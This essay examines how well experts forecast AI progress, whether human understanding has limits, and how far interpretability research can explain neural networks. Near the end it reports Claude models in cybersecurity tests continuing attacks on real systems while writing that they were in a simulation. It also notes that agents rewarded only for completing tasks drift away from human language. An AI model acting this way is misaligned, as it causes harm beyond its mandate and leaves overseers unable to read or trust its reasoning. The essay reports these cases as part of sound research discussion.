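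In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predictions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI tests. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. But participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

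Another example is FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In November 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of the hardest, expected AI to take at least several years to solve them. In July 2025 Epoch launched Tier 4, a set of 50 even harder problems, and the best AI model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it was no longer hard enough to measure progress.

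The two scores are not for exactly the same problems. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. Those errors may have caused some of the early failures. But even if they had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a perfect model would still have scored 58%, so the errors can't explain most of the gap.

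The time it takes to solve a problem depends on effort as well as difficulty, so these forecasts reflect expectations about both. AI companies have greatly increased their spending and computing power since 2022, and forecasters may have judged the difficulty correctly but underestimated the effort. To tell which they misjudged, we would need forecasts of how much computing power a gold medal would take, as well as when somebody would win one.

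The recent underestimates also mostly concern tests with a clear standard of success. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train radiologists, whose job includes much more than reading scans. Forecasters may overestimate how hard well-defined tests are for AI and underestimate how hard whole jobs are, but a few examples can't establish this.

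### Solved problems and open ones

People remember many of these cases, including the four historical ones from the chemistry of the stars to India's food supply, because somebody was strikingly wrong. A solved problem has an end date, usually has a name attached to it, and attracts more attention than an unsolved one. Anyone who collects memorable solutions will therefore find many experts who overestimated the difficulty.

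A solution can refute an expert's prediction that nobody will ever solve a problem, but more years of failure can't confirm it. So unless the problem has been proved unsolvable, as the halting problem has, any such prediction that has been settled was wrong. Predictions of early success, by contrast, have a deadline, so everyone can see when they fail.

Suppose that in 1925 experts listed 100 open problems and gave each a 20% chance of being solved within 50 years. If people had solved 20 of them by 1975, the experts' forecasts would have been right on average. But a book about the 20 solutions would cover only problems that were solved despite the experts' doubts, and would leave out the 80 that remained unsolved, as the experts had thought likely.

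Leaving out open problems also makes problems seem to take less time to solve than they do. Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette collected both proved and open mathematical conjectures for *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2013). They could not reject a simple model in which each open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being proved in any year, which makes the average wait about 100 years. Under that model, about 39% of conjectures would be proved within 50 years, after an average wait of 23 years. Anyone who counted only those conjectures would underestimate the average wait for all of them by a factor of more than four.

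To test whether people generally overestimate complexity, researchers would need:

1. A list of problems from many fields, drawn up before anyone knew which ones people would solve.
2. A clear standard for what counts as solving each one, which would exclude wicked problems.
3. Experts' probabilities, recorded at the start, that people will solve each problem by a given date with a given amount of effort.
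4. A count at the deadline that includes the problems still open.

If people solved many more problems than the probabilities implied, with no more effort than the experts had assumed, the experts overestimated the difficulty. Recording the effort matters because if everybody thinks a problem is hopeless, few people will work on it, and it may stay unsolved for that reason alone.

Nobody appears to have gathered such a sample. The 2022 tournament recorded probabilities and deadlines, but only a few years of outcomes are known so far. Bloom and colleagues measured effort but did not compare it with what researchers had expected, and they acknowledge that their case studies may not be representative. Hisano and Sornette included open problems, but they warn that their data are incomplete and that growth in the number of mathematicians obscures the pattern. Their data also do not record how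 hard mathematicians thought each conjecture was when it was new.

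## Whether human understanding has an upper limit

An unsolved problem may only need more effort, or it may be beyond human understanding. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be explained. If he is right, no AI system could understand something that people never could.

### Deutsch's argument

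The argument runs through several chapters of the book, and it is easier to test as a list:

1. People with external memory, such as paper or a computer, can carry out any computation that any other thinking thing can, given enough time.
2. People can create new explanations, and no fixed limit restricts the subjects they can explain.
3. So people can understand whatever can be explained.
4. An AI that could think would be an explainer of the same kind, so it could differ from people only in speed and memory.

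Deutsch (2019) adds in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that technology can remove even the differences in speed and memory, because the hardware that makes an AI faster could make human thought faster too.

Deutsch's claim is narrower than it may sound. When the science writer John Horgan asked him about free will in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he said that explaining something is not the same as predicting it. Chaos and the halting problem therefore don't refute him, since people can explain why those limits exist. Deutsch also told Horgan that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". The word "worth" may protect this claim from counterexamples, because he could say that any permanent mystery was not worth understanding.

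### Following the steps without understanding them

The first premise is about computational universality, the ability to run any program that any other computer can run. This ability is very common. Rule 110, one of the 256 elementary cellular automata, can carry out any computation if its row of cells is long enough and starts in the right pattern, though nobody thinks the row of cells understands anything.

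The second premise is about explanatory universality, the ability to create an explanation of anything that has one. Deutsch doesn't claim that a universal computer automatically has this ability. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argues that a program could in principle reproduce whatever a physical object does, so artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think as generally as a person, must be possible. But he complains that researchers had made no progress towards it in six decades. They had universal computers throughout that time, so by his account they lacked a program that creates explanations.

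A six-year-old can follow the rules of logic as a card game. One rule might be to put down a green card if both cards on the table are green, and a red card otherwise, which is how a computer combines two statements with "and". With enough cards, rules and patience, the child could carry out every step of a calculation in quantum theory. But the child wouldn't know what the cards stood for, be able to explain the result, or notice if one of the rules was wrong.

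The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Some philosophers reply that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese. Even if that is true, the man himself doesn't, and Deutsch's conclusion is about what people can understand. The first premise therefore gives that conclusion very little support, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the second.

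### Where universality begins

According to Deutsch, people became able to explain things because their ancestors learned to make clothes and campfires by imitation. Somebody who watches another person cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling has to guess an explanation of what each action is for, and correct it when it turns out wrong. He thinks people create all new knowledge in the same way, by guessing and criticising. This is a plausible account of why people can explain things their ancestors never met, but it doesn't show that guessing and criticising will work on every subject.

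It is also unclear who has this ability. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether everybody can explain whatever the cleverest people can. He said that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and that these adults can't find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch answered that too many people score this low for their brains to be the obstacle, so it must be what they have learned and what they want to learn. He gave the example of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives, forced to emigrate, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

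Patel objected that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQs. Deutsch replied that something nobody has measured, such as how adults treat the twins at the age of four, might explain the similarity. Twin studies compare test scores, so they can't show whether people who score lower would eventually understand the same things. But if Deutsch can blame culture or motivation for any failure to understand, it is hard to see what evidence could count against him.

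The same question came up in an online debate about how far a superintelligent AI could surpass people. One writer argued that minds became universal learners somewhere between honeybees and humans, and that there is no higher level to reach. On this view, a superintelligence would be something like a very clever person with a huge memory who thought very fast. Another participant asked whether people with IQs of 70, 80 or 90 are universal learners. If universality is all or nothing, it should begin somewhere on this scale or below it, but if it comes in degrees, some other mind could have more of it than any human.

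Deutsch can say that the threshold lies below almost everybody, at the level of serious brain damage, and a threshold can be real even if nobody can locate it exactly. A harder objection from the same debate is that "universal" may only mean universal for the things we have thought of so far. Ordinary digits without a decimal point can express every whole number but not one half. Someone who had only ever counted whole objects might believe that these digits could express every number.

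### How much a finite mind can take in

Real minds also have limited time and memory. Somebody who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, every day for 40 years, would read about 1.75 billion words:

250 × 60 × 8 × 365 × 40 = 1,752,000,000

Companies often don't publish how much text they use to train their newest models, but Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for its Qwen3 models of 2025. At three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is about 27 trillion words, or as much as roughly 15,000 people read in their lifetimes. The conversion is rough because the text includes many languages and computer code. Still, an expert quoted in Davis Vanguard's *Meditations* (2026) understated the amount by saying that standard models train on more than anyone could read in "several lifetimes".

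A good explanation is usually far shorter than the data it explains, so we can learn little about understanding from this comparison. Kepler didn't need to memorise every position of Mars once he had his two rules. The figure of 1.75 billion words is more useful as a limit on the length of explanations. If the shortest explanation of something were two billion words long, no unaided person could finish it, but a mind with more time and memory might. Nobody knows whether anything important needs an explanation that long.

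Deutsch would call this a difference only in speed and memory. But by that standard, the person who has the cryptographic file without the seed also lacks only time. If one observer needs a year for a task and another needs 10^50 years, the second will never finish it, even though the difference is one of degree.

People in the online debate illustrated this point with a medieval lord who faces an enemy with gunpowder. The enemy is only somewhat ahead in knowledge, but the lord has no idea what is happening to him. The writer who started the debate conceded that an AI able to think about many things at once might have a "qualitatively huge" advantage, but he still doubted that it could solve problems that people would never solve. Someone else replied that an AI would be just as dangerous either way. That seems right, since people have limited time to respond to a danger. But the distinction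 matters to whether human understanding has an upper limit, because people who are merely slower can catch up given enough time.

Technology probably can't equalise speed and memory in the way Deutsch needs. A faster computer finishes calculations sooner, but it doesn't make its owner think any faster. To speed up thinking, engineers would have to build hardware that works as part of the brain, and nobody yet knows how to do that for abstract thought. Deutsch told Patel that if some concept did require special brain hardware, an artificial device could send the rest of the brain the same signals as that hardware. He also guessed that someone could give an ape a human mind by making intricate changes to its neurons. But if such changes count, apes can understand quantum theory too, and we learn little about people as they are now from the claim that they can understand everything.

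### Chimpanzees and closed minds

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Horgan quotes him with approval in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, and adds that natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes or protein folding. But people have learned a good deal about both, and natural selection didn't shape them to do algebra either. Evolution gives us no reason to expect that human minds can understand everything, but we can't infer from it where their limits are.

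Horgan's better evidence is quantum mechanics. He argues that physicists accept it because its predictions are extraordinarily accurate, even though most physicists can't make sense of it. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense under the many-worlds interpretation, in which a particle takes every path open to it, each in a different universe. About 15% of the physicists in a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature* preferred this interpretation, so *Scientific American* exaggerates when it says that "vanishingly few" physicists other than Deutsch find it compelling. But no interpretation had more than 36% support, a century after physicists worked out the theory.

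The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, published in 1989, gave the idea of a limit a definition. A mind is "cognitively closed" to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to electrons. McGinn believes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and that people are closed to it. One of his arguments uses bats, which find their way by echoes:

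1. Suppose we had a full theory of how brains produce conscious experience.
2. It would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes.
3. To understand that explanation, we would have to grasp what the experience is like.
4. Only a creature that has such experiences can grasp what they are like, and we don't have them.
5. So we could not understand the theory.

The third step is the weakest. A scientist blind from birth can learn how the eye and brain tell red from green, and it is unclear why a theory of how an experience arises should also have to convey the experience. McGinn argues that a theory of consciousness could not do one without the other, but someone who doubts this could accept the rest of his argument and still expect people to find a theory. He also points to how long people have failed to solve the problem, which he calls "suggestive, but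 scarcely conclusive".

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) object that McGinn conflates two kinds of failure. People might be unable to produce the true theory of consciousness, or they might produce it and be unable to understand it intuitively. McGinn concludes that people can't produce the true theory, but his evidence is mostly about how baffling they find consciousness. They could have a correct theory and still find it bewildering.

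Quantum mechanics may show a limit to what people find intuitive, but it is weak evidence that there are truths they can't discover or use. Physicists disagree about what the theory implies about the world, and many still find it strange. But they can use it to design lasers, adapt it to new materials and identify where it has to be combined with other theories, and these abilities are a large part of understanding something.

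### Whether a limit would be supernatural

Deutsch replies to Rees that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can make up for it. But Deutsch argues that if Rees means we could never understand some things whatever help we had, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable. Deutsch thinks this is no better than an appeal to the supernatural, and that anyone who accepts a realm only superhumans can explain had no reason to give up the Greek gods.

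The second half of this doesn't follow, because something people can't explain may still have an explanation. McGinn argues that electrons aren't miraculous just because monkeys can't conceive of them, and he thinks whatever produces consciousness is equally natural. Deutsch can get from "people can't explain it" to "it is inexplicable" only by assuming that people can explain everything that has an explanation. That assumption is his second premise, which Rees was already questioning.

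The comparison with the gods works much better as advice about how to do research. Saying that the answer is beyond human minds would explain any failure equally well, as "Zeus was angry" would. It also gives people a reason to stop looking, which can be a bad one, as Comte's was about the stars. These objections apply to declaring a particular problem beyond us without a strong argument, not to the general view that some truths may be beyond us.

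People would also find it hard to tell whether they had reached a limit. McGinn points out that a mind can recognise a problem that it has no way of solving, so a problem beyond us might look just like one that nobody has solved yet. An AI could provide better evidence. Suppose it answered such a problem, its answers passed every test, and it tried every way it could to teach people why they were right. Deutsch's second premise would look doubtful if generations of able students still could not understand, while their success would support it, though only for that problem.

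### Serving the ants

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines being on the wrong side of a very large gap. He writes short memoirs by humans who serve ants faithfully, as the ants themselves would understand it. In the first, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, and when a disease wipes out whole colonies they have no idea what to do, because studying disease was never one of their tasks. In others, they have learned about infection, but the ants' limits get in the way:

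- The humans may only give the ants information. They manage to tell them where food and predators are, but can't explain infectious disease to them.
- The humans may act, but only in ways that ants could recognise. They turn infected ants away from the nest, but they may not develop a drug against the fungus.
- A council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and ends up putting some of them on very fast spaceships.

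Conitzer worries that people may stand in the same relation to a superintelligent AI. They could then neither follow its reasons nor give it sensible instructions, because the best options would not fit any concept they have.

The memoirs illustrate what such a gap would mean, but they aren't evidence that there will be one, and Conitzer doesn't claim they are. He also considers a milder possibility, in which an AI understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime's study, or as a few generations could by working together. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions. Conitzer is sceptical of this possibility. Humans appeared so recently that he finds it implausible that they are already close to the peak, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important is beyond them.

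Unlike ants, people can ask questions and understand explanations. A doctor who travelled back to Florence in 1348 could tell people in the street that creatures too small to see were causing the plague, and that fleas were spreading them. They might not believe it, but they would understand it, and someone would probably ask how to get rid of the fleas. So some gaps that look enormous are gaps in knowledge, and an afternoon's explanation can do much to close them. But we can't infer that every gap between people and a future AI would be of this kind.

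Conitzer and Deutsch disagree less than they seem to. Conitzer assumes that human brains stay roughly as they are and that people use AI only by communicating with it. Deutsch, when pressed, relies on adding hardware to the brain. Both could be right if there are things people can't understand with their present brains but could understand with enhanced ones.

### One person, many people, and people with machines

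The literacy question, the limit of 1.75 billion words and most of Horgan's case from quantum mechanics are about what individuals can manage. A community can get round some individual limits by dividing up the work. For example, about 100 mathematicians proved a theorem that lists all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. The proof fills more than 10,000 pages across several hundred papers. One person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day could finish it in about five weeks, but would understand almost none of it. Very few people have ever understood the whole proof, but between them mathematicians could explain its parts. They also found a serious gap, which two of them filled in 2004 with over 1,000 more pages.

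This works when an explanation comes in parts that people can understand separately, like the rooms in Simon's building. It works less well when somebody has to hold many parts in mind at once to see why the whole thing is true. It doesn't help with the limits that Rees and McGinn have in mind, because if human minds can't form a certain concept, adding more people won't change that.

Deutsch's and Conitzer's arguments are both about people who have machines to help them, though Conitzer allows only machines that people can talk to. Chess gives some idea of how much such machines might help. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* reports that today's top grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation because they study with chess engines, even though the best engines often play in ways that nobody fully understands. Studying with engines has raised the level that human players can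 reach, though the engines still play better.

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts that AlphaZero used and that were new to human players. 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*, describes the experiment. Kim picked out several of these concepts and checked that a weaker network could learn them. She then showed the grandmasters positions from games in which AlphaZero had applied them. The grandmasters became better at solving such positions, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the purpose of AlphaZero's moves. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Even so, people were able to learn at least some of AlphaZero's concepts that they had not found for themselves.

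Deutsch doesn't consider a chess engine or a language model an explainer. Digital Trends' *the father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person* reports his view that language models offer correlations without explanations. If that is right, his fourth premise doesn't apply to them, and they could produce correct answers that neither they nor people understand. Those answers might still have explanations, but people would have to find them without the models' help.

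Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, expects AI to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, and calls this unacceptable because the whole purpose of physics is to understand. According to 72news.ru, he hopes for tools that break such solutions into pieces small enough for people to follow, which he thinks may well be neural networks too. Kim is cautious about how far her own method would carry over to science, where chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart. Scientists must also be able to explain to colleagues why a solution works, while a grandmaster can be content with finding the right move.

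## Whether people can understand how AI systems work

Even if people can understand anything that has a manageable explanation, AI systems might have no explanation short enough to read. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this will be true of some decisions by the most advanced systems. His argument is mainly about neural networks, which turn an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of numbers called weights. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the outputs are good enough.

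1. A decision by a large network depends on all its weights, which may number in the billions.
2. A completely accurate explanation of the decision has to include all of them, so it is "just a copy" of the network.
3. A shorter explanation leaves something out, so it is less accurate.
4. No person can take in the full copy.
5. So no explanation of the decision is both completely accurate and comprehensible.

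The fourth step is hard to dispute. Somebody could read 1.75 billion words in 40 years. If each word described one weight, that would cover less than 2% of a network with 100 billion weights. Yampolskiy calls the conclusion unexplainability. He adds a second claim, incomprehensibility, which is that for certain decisions no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation. He accepts that neither claim applies to simple systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses.

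He supports the second and third steps by pointing out that no compression method can shorten every string of bits without losing information. This is true, but it doesn't show that a trained network is one of the strings that can't be shortened. The exact weights probably can't be shortened much, because training usually starts from random numbers and leaves traces of them. But those traces may matter little to the network's behaviour, just as soup stains matter little to the pattern of a necktie in Gell-Mann's example.

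One of Yampolskiy's examples also counts against his argument. He writes that a chess program could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. That explanation is completely accurate, and a good player could follow it, even though it contains none of the program's weights. It explains why the move is right, but the five steps apply only to explanations of how a program found its answer.

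### From "not completely" to "not adequately"

About four litres of air contain 10²³ molecules. A complete description of their motion at one instant would need three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its velocity, or 6 × 10²³ numbers in all. Yet somebody who wants to know what happens to the pressure when a piston halves the volume can use a short formula:

PV = NkT

P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature and k a constant. If the temperature stays the same, halving V doubles P.

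The formula isn't completely accurate, because it treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) call a simplification like this a "felicitous falsehood", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for something that isn't literally true but is true enough to show how something works. Physicists can also explain why the formula holds and where it fails, for example when the gas is close to turning into a liquid. They understand the gas by any ordinary standard, even though they completely fail Yampolskiy's. People don't understand bicycles by his standard either, so AI isn't special in this respect.

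Yampolskiy writes that there is a "huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it". That is sometimes true, depending on what the missing part affects. Barrett and colleagues suggest that anyone responsible for deploying an AI system should list what they don't understand about it and ask whether their decision depends on each item. Gaps that don't affect the decision are harmless. For the rest, they have to learn the missing part, find good grounds for trusting someone who understands it, or hold off deciding.

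The same test applies to Yampolskiy's example of a network that approves or refuses mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. He objects that an explanation based on the one or two most important facts ignores the other 98, which also contributed. But suppose an applicant scores 20 and needs 50, that a recent bankruptcy took 60 points off her score, and that the other 99 facts together could have changed it by at most 10. Then the bankruptcy explains the refusal, because she would have been approved without it and no change to the other facts would have been enough. If instead each of the 100 facts had taken 0.6 points off a starting score of 100, she would have scored 40, and no one or two facts would explain the refusal. Even then, it would be accurate to tell her that she was slightly weak on everything.

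So Yampolskiy's argument that people can't understand AI systems completely doesn't show that they can't understand them adequately. But the gas example doesn't show that people can understand neural networks adequately. A gas's summary quantities are useful because its molecules move in a disorderly way, like the balls on Weaver's huge billiard table. Training gives a network's weights a structure, and their average reveals almost nothing about what the network does. If a network has useful summary quantities, researchers have to find them by some form of coarse-graining other than averaging. Much of interpretability research, which tries to explain in human terms what happens inside a trained AI model, is a search for such quantities.

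### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known success involves a small network that adds numbers "modulo 113", meaning it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which leaves 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a tiny version of the type of network behind chatbots) on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it quite suddenly started getting nearly all the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

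The network has more than 200,000 weights, and a printout of them looks like a table of meaningless decimals. Nanda and colleagues analysed them with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. The part of the network that reads in the numbers used only six of 56 possible frequencies to any real extent, and the later parts used five. From this they worked out the network's method, which amounts to placing the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adding angles:

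1. Choose a frequency k and let w = 2πk/113. Represent the two numbers, a and b, by the cosines and sines of the angles wa and wb.
2. Combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. Give each possible answer c a score:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
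   The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. Do the same for the other frequencies, add up the scores, and pick the answer with the highest total.

With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 3.19 degrees apart, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. Their sum is 477.9 degrees. This is the same position on the circle as 117.9 degrees, which is the position of 37, so no separate step is needed to take the remainder.

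One frequency isn't enough in practice, because a cosine is nearly flat around its peak. With k = 1, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998, almost as much as 37. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and most of them put 37 and 38 far apart on the circle. If all five count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 38 gets about −2.

This description accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested it by changing the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to the level of guessing, while removing all the others improved it slightly. The description also explained the sudden jump. The network had been gradually building up the circular method while it still relied on memorised answers, and the jump came as training removed those answers.

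So this network does have summary quantities, which are five frequencies and their angles. They were as hard to see in the table of weights as Kepler's ellipse was in a table of Mars's positions.

### Other solutions to the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes to a network's design could lead it to solve the same problem by a second method, which they named after pizza. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3, 11 + 2 and 12 + 1 all give 1. If you mark the point halfway between the two numbers in each pair, all three midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so a network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. This method uses absolute values, which some networks can compute more easily than the multiplication used in the clock method.

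The pizza method can't distinguish between some pairs of numbers that have different sums. For example, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer 32.8% of the time, and three circles together did so 91.4% of the time. Zhong and colleagues also found networks whose methods were more complex than the clock or pizza method and didn't use circles at all.

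*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one more abstract method. That would be good news for interpretability, since explanations would be of limited use if every network needed its own, even for addition. The proposed method is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several partial clues. For example, 14 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. Each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only one candidate is in every group. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a quite different type of network, an image generator that had learned to add numbers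 shown as pictures.

Networks can also learn multiplication modulo a prime number. When researchers applied the Fourier transform that had worked for addition, they found every frequency in use, which suggested that multiplication relied on a different and less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this apparent complexity to the researchers' choice of transform rather than to the network itself. With a transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents, as people once did with tables of logarithms. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is the remainder of 3² and 6 is the remainder of 3³, so 2 × 6 has the same remainder as 3⁵, which is 5.

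All these networks do something people already knew how to do. Researchers knew what a good solution might look like and could check every possible input, but neither is true of a large language model.

### How far this has carried to large models

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing and used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's smaller commercial models. A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, built from about 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many have a recognisable subject, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers could then graph which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

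When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and then led to the answer "Austin". The researchers checked this by replacing the Texas features with features for California, which changed the answer to "Sacramento". To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one path and worked out its last digit along another. But when the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

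The researchers wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph captures only part of what happens in the model. The substitute model produced the same next word as the original in only about half of cases. The method also didn't explain how the model decides which earlier words to attend to, and analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work.

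OpenAI has tried to train networks that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained language models with nearly all their weights forced to zero, so that each unit was connected to only a few others. They looked for the smallest part of a model that could still do a simple task, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text in a computer program. In one model, one unit detects that a quotation has started, another distinguishes single from double marks, and a later step copies this information to the place where the text ends. On average, the parts needed for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

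In Simon's terms, these models are closer to being nearly decomposable. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, complains of the "total incomprehensibility" of what goes on inside neural networks, and blames it partly on their lack of separate parts. "Total" is too strong for the addition network, and OpenAI's results suggest that engineers can build networks with more separate parts. But Gao and colleagues estimated that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and they had not been able to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Much of what happens even in these small models remains unexplained.

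In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues presented a third approach, which looks for the part of a model's internal activity that it could put into words. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method, called the Jacobian lens, finds patterns of internal activity that make particular words more likely to appear later in the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns J-space and compare it to a global workspace, a term from theories of consciousness for information available to the whole mind. Researchers can use the lens to see what a model could report, even if it hasn't.

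By design, the lens reveals little about activity that affects the model's behaviour but that the model can't put into words. J-space is only part of what goes on inside a model. A related method, the natural language autoencoder, can measure how much words leave out. It translates internal activity into an ordinary sentence, then tries to reconstruct the activity from that sentence alone, and a worse reconstruction means the sentence missed more.

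What a model writes about itself is a poor substitute for these methods. Pierucci and colleagues describe how Anthropic investigated cybersecurity tests in which Claude models attacked real systems after being told they were in a simulation. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. But the attacks did not reliably stop when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real. Anthropic revised its first account of the incident and warned against inferring what Claude "believed" from its written reasoning alone.

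### Distinctions that people may lack

Pierucci and colleagues also make the most ambitious case for scepticism. They argue that language models may use "distinctions for which no adequate concept exists within the human conceptual repertoire", which they call xeno-representations, from the Greek for "foreign". Researchers might be able to locate one, measure it and show that it affects what the model does, but still be unable to say what it represents.

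Their formal argument is that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions. If a model's internal state can vary continuously, it has infinitely many possible states, and every set of those states is a possible distinction. Cantor's theorem implies that there are more of these sets than finite descriptions, so most distinctions have no description. But a real model has a finite number of states, so every distinction has a description in principle, though most of the descriptions would be far too long to use.

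This proves very little about AI, because most sets of the gas's possible states have no usable description either, and people still understand pressure. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these distinctions are arbitrary and that a model doesn't use them. As they say, whether a model uses any distinctions that people lack is an empirical question.

They are more persuasive about why nobody has found one. Researchers usually start with a human concept, such as truth or refusal, and search the model for something that matches it. Even when they start without a concept, they tend to judge the results by whether somebody can label them. They would therefore find mostly familiar concepts even if the model contained many unfamiliar ones. Simon warned of a similar bias in the systems that people manage to describe.

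The paper's examples of xeno-representations are all hypothetical. One is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. "An expectation that gets overturned" roughly covers all four, but the model might be grouping them by something more exact. People could perhaps learn that concept too, since chess grandmasters seem to have picked up some of AlphaZero's. Pierucci and colleagues avoid declaring anything permanently unknowable, and they allow that researchers might come to understand such a feature in stages. Their claim is about the concepts people have now, so it could be true even if Deutsch is right that people can understand whatever can be explained.

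They also give a reason why the problem could get worse. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, which should give them many human concepts. But companies may increasingly train AI agents to cooperate with each other. In earlier experiments by Lee, Cho and Kiela, agents that had learned to communicate in human language drifted away from it when they were rewarded only for completing a task. So what researchers learn about today's models may not apply to models trained this way.

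Barrett and colleagues are sceptical for more practical reasons. They spent 12 weeks working through an imaginary case in which a robot manufacturer wants to let an AI agent write its software. They couldn't find an adequate safety argument for the decision as first stated, so they replaced it with a smaller decision, whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. They also treat it as true enough that nobody can inspect or list all the goals an AI system has learned under current training methods, because researchers haven't yet devised the interpretability methods this would need and tests of behaviour are inadequate. They add that they would need more theoretical work to be confident that this will remain true.

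Their paper proposes a method and reports no experiments on AI models, so it is weak evidence about what people can understand. But both optimists and pessimists can accept its point that an inability to understand a system may itself be worth knowing about. The possibility that researchers will understand a system in 20 years doesn't help someone who has to decide this month whether to deploy it.

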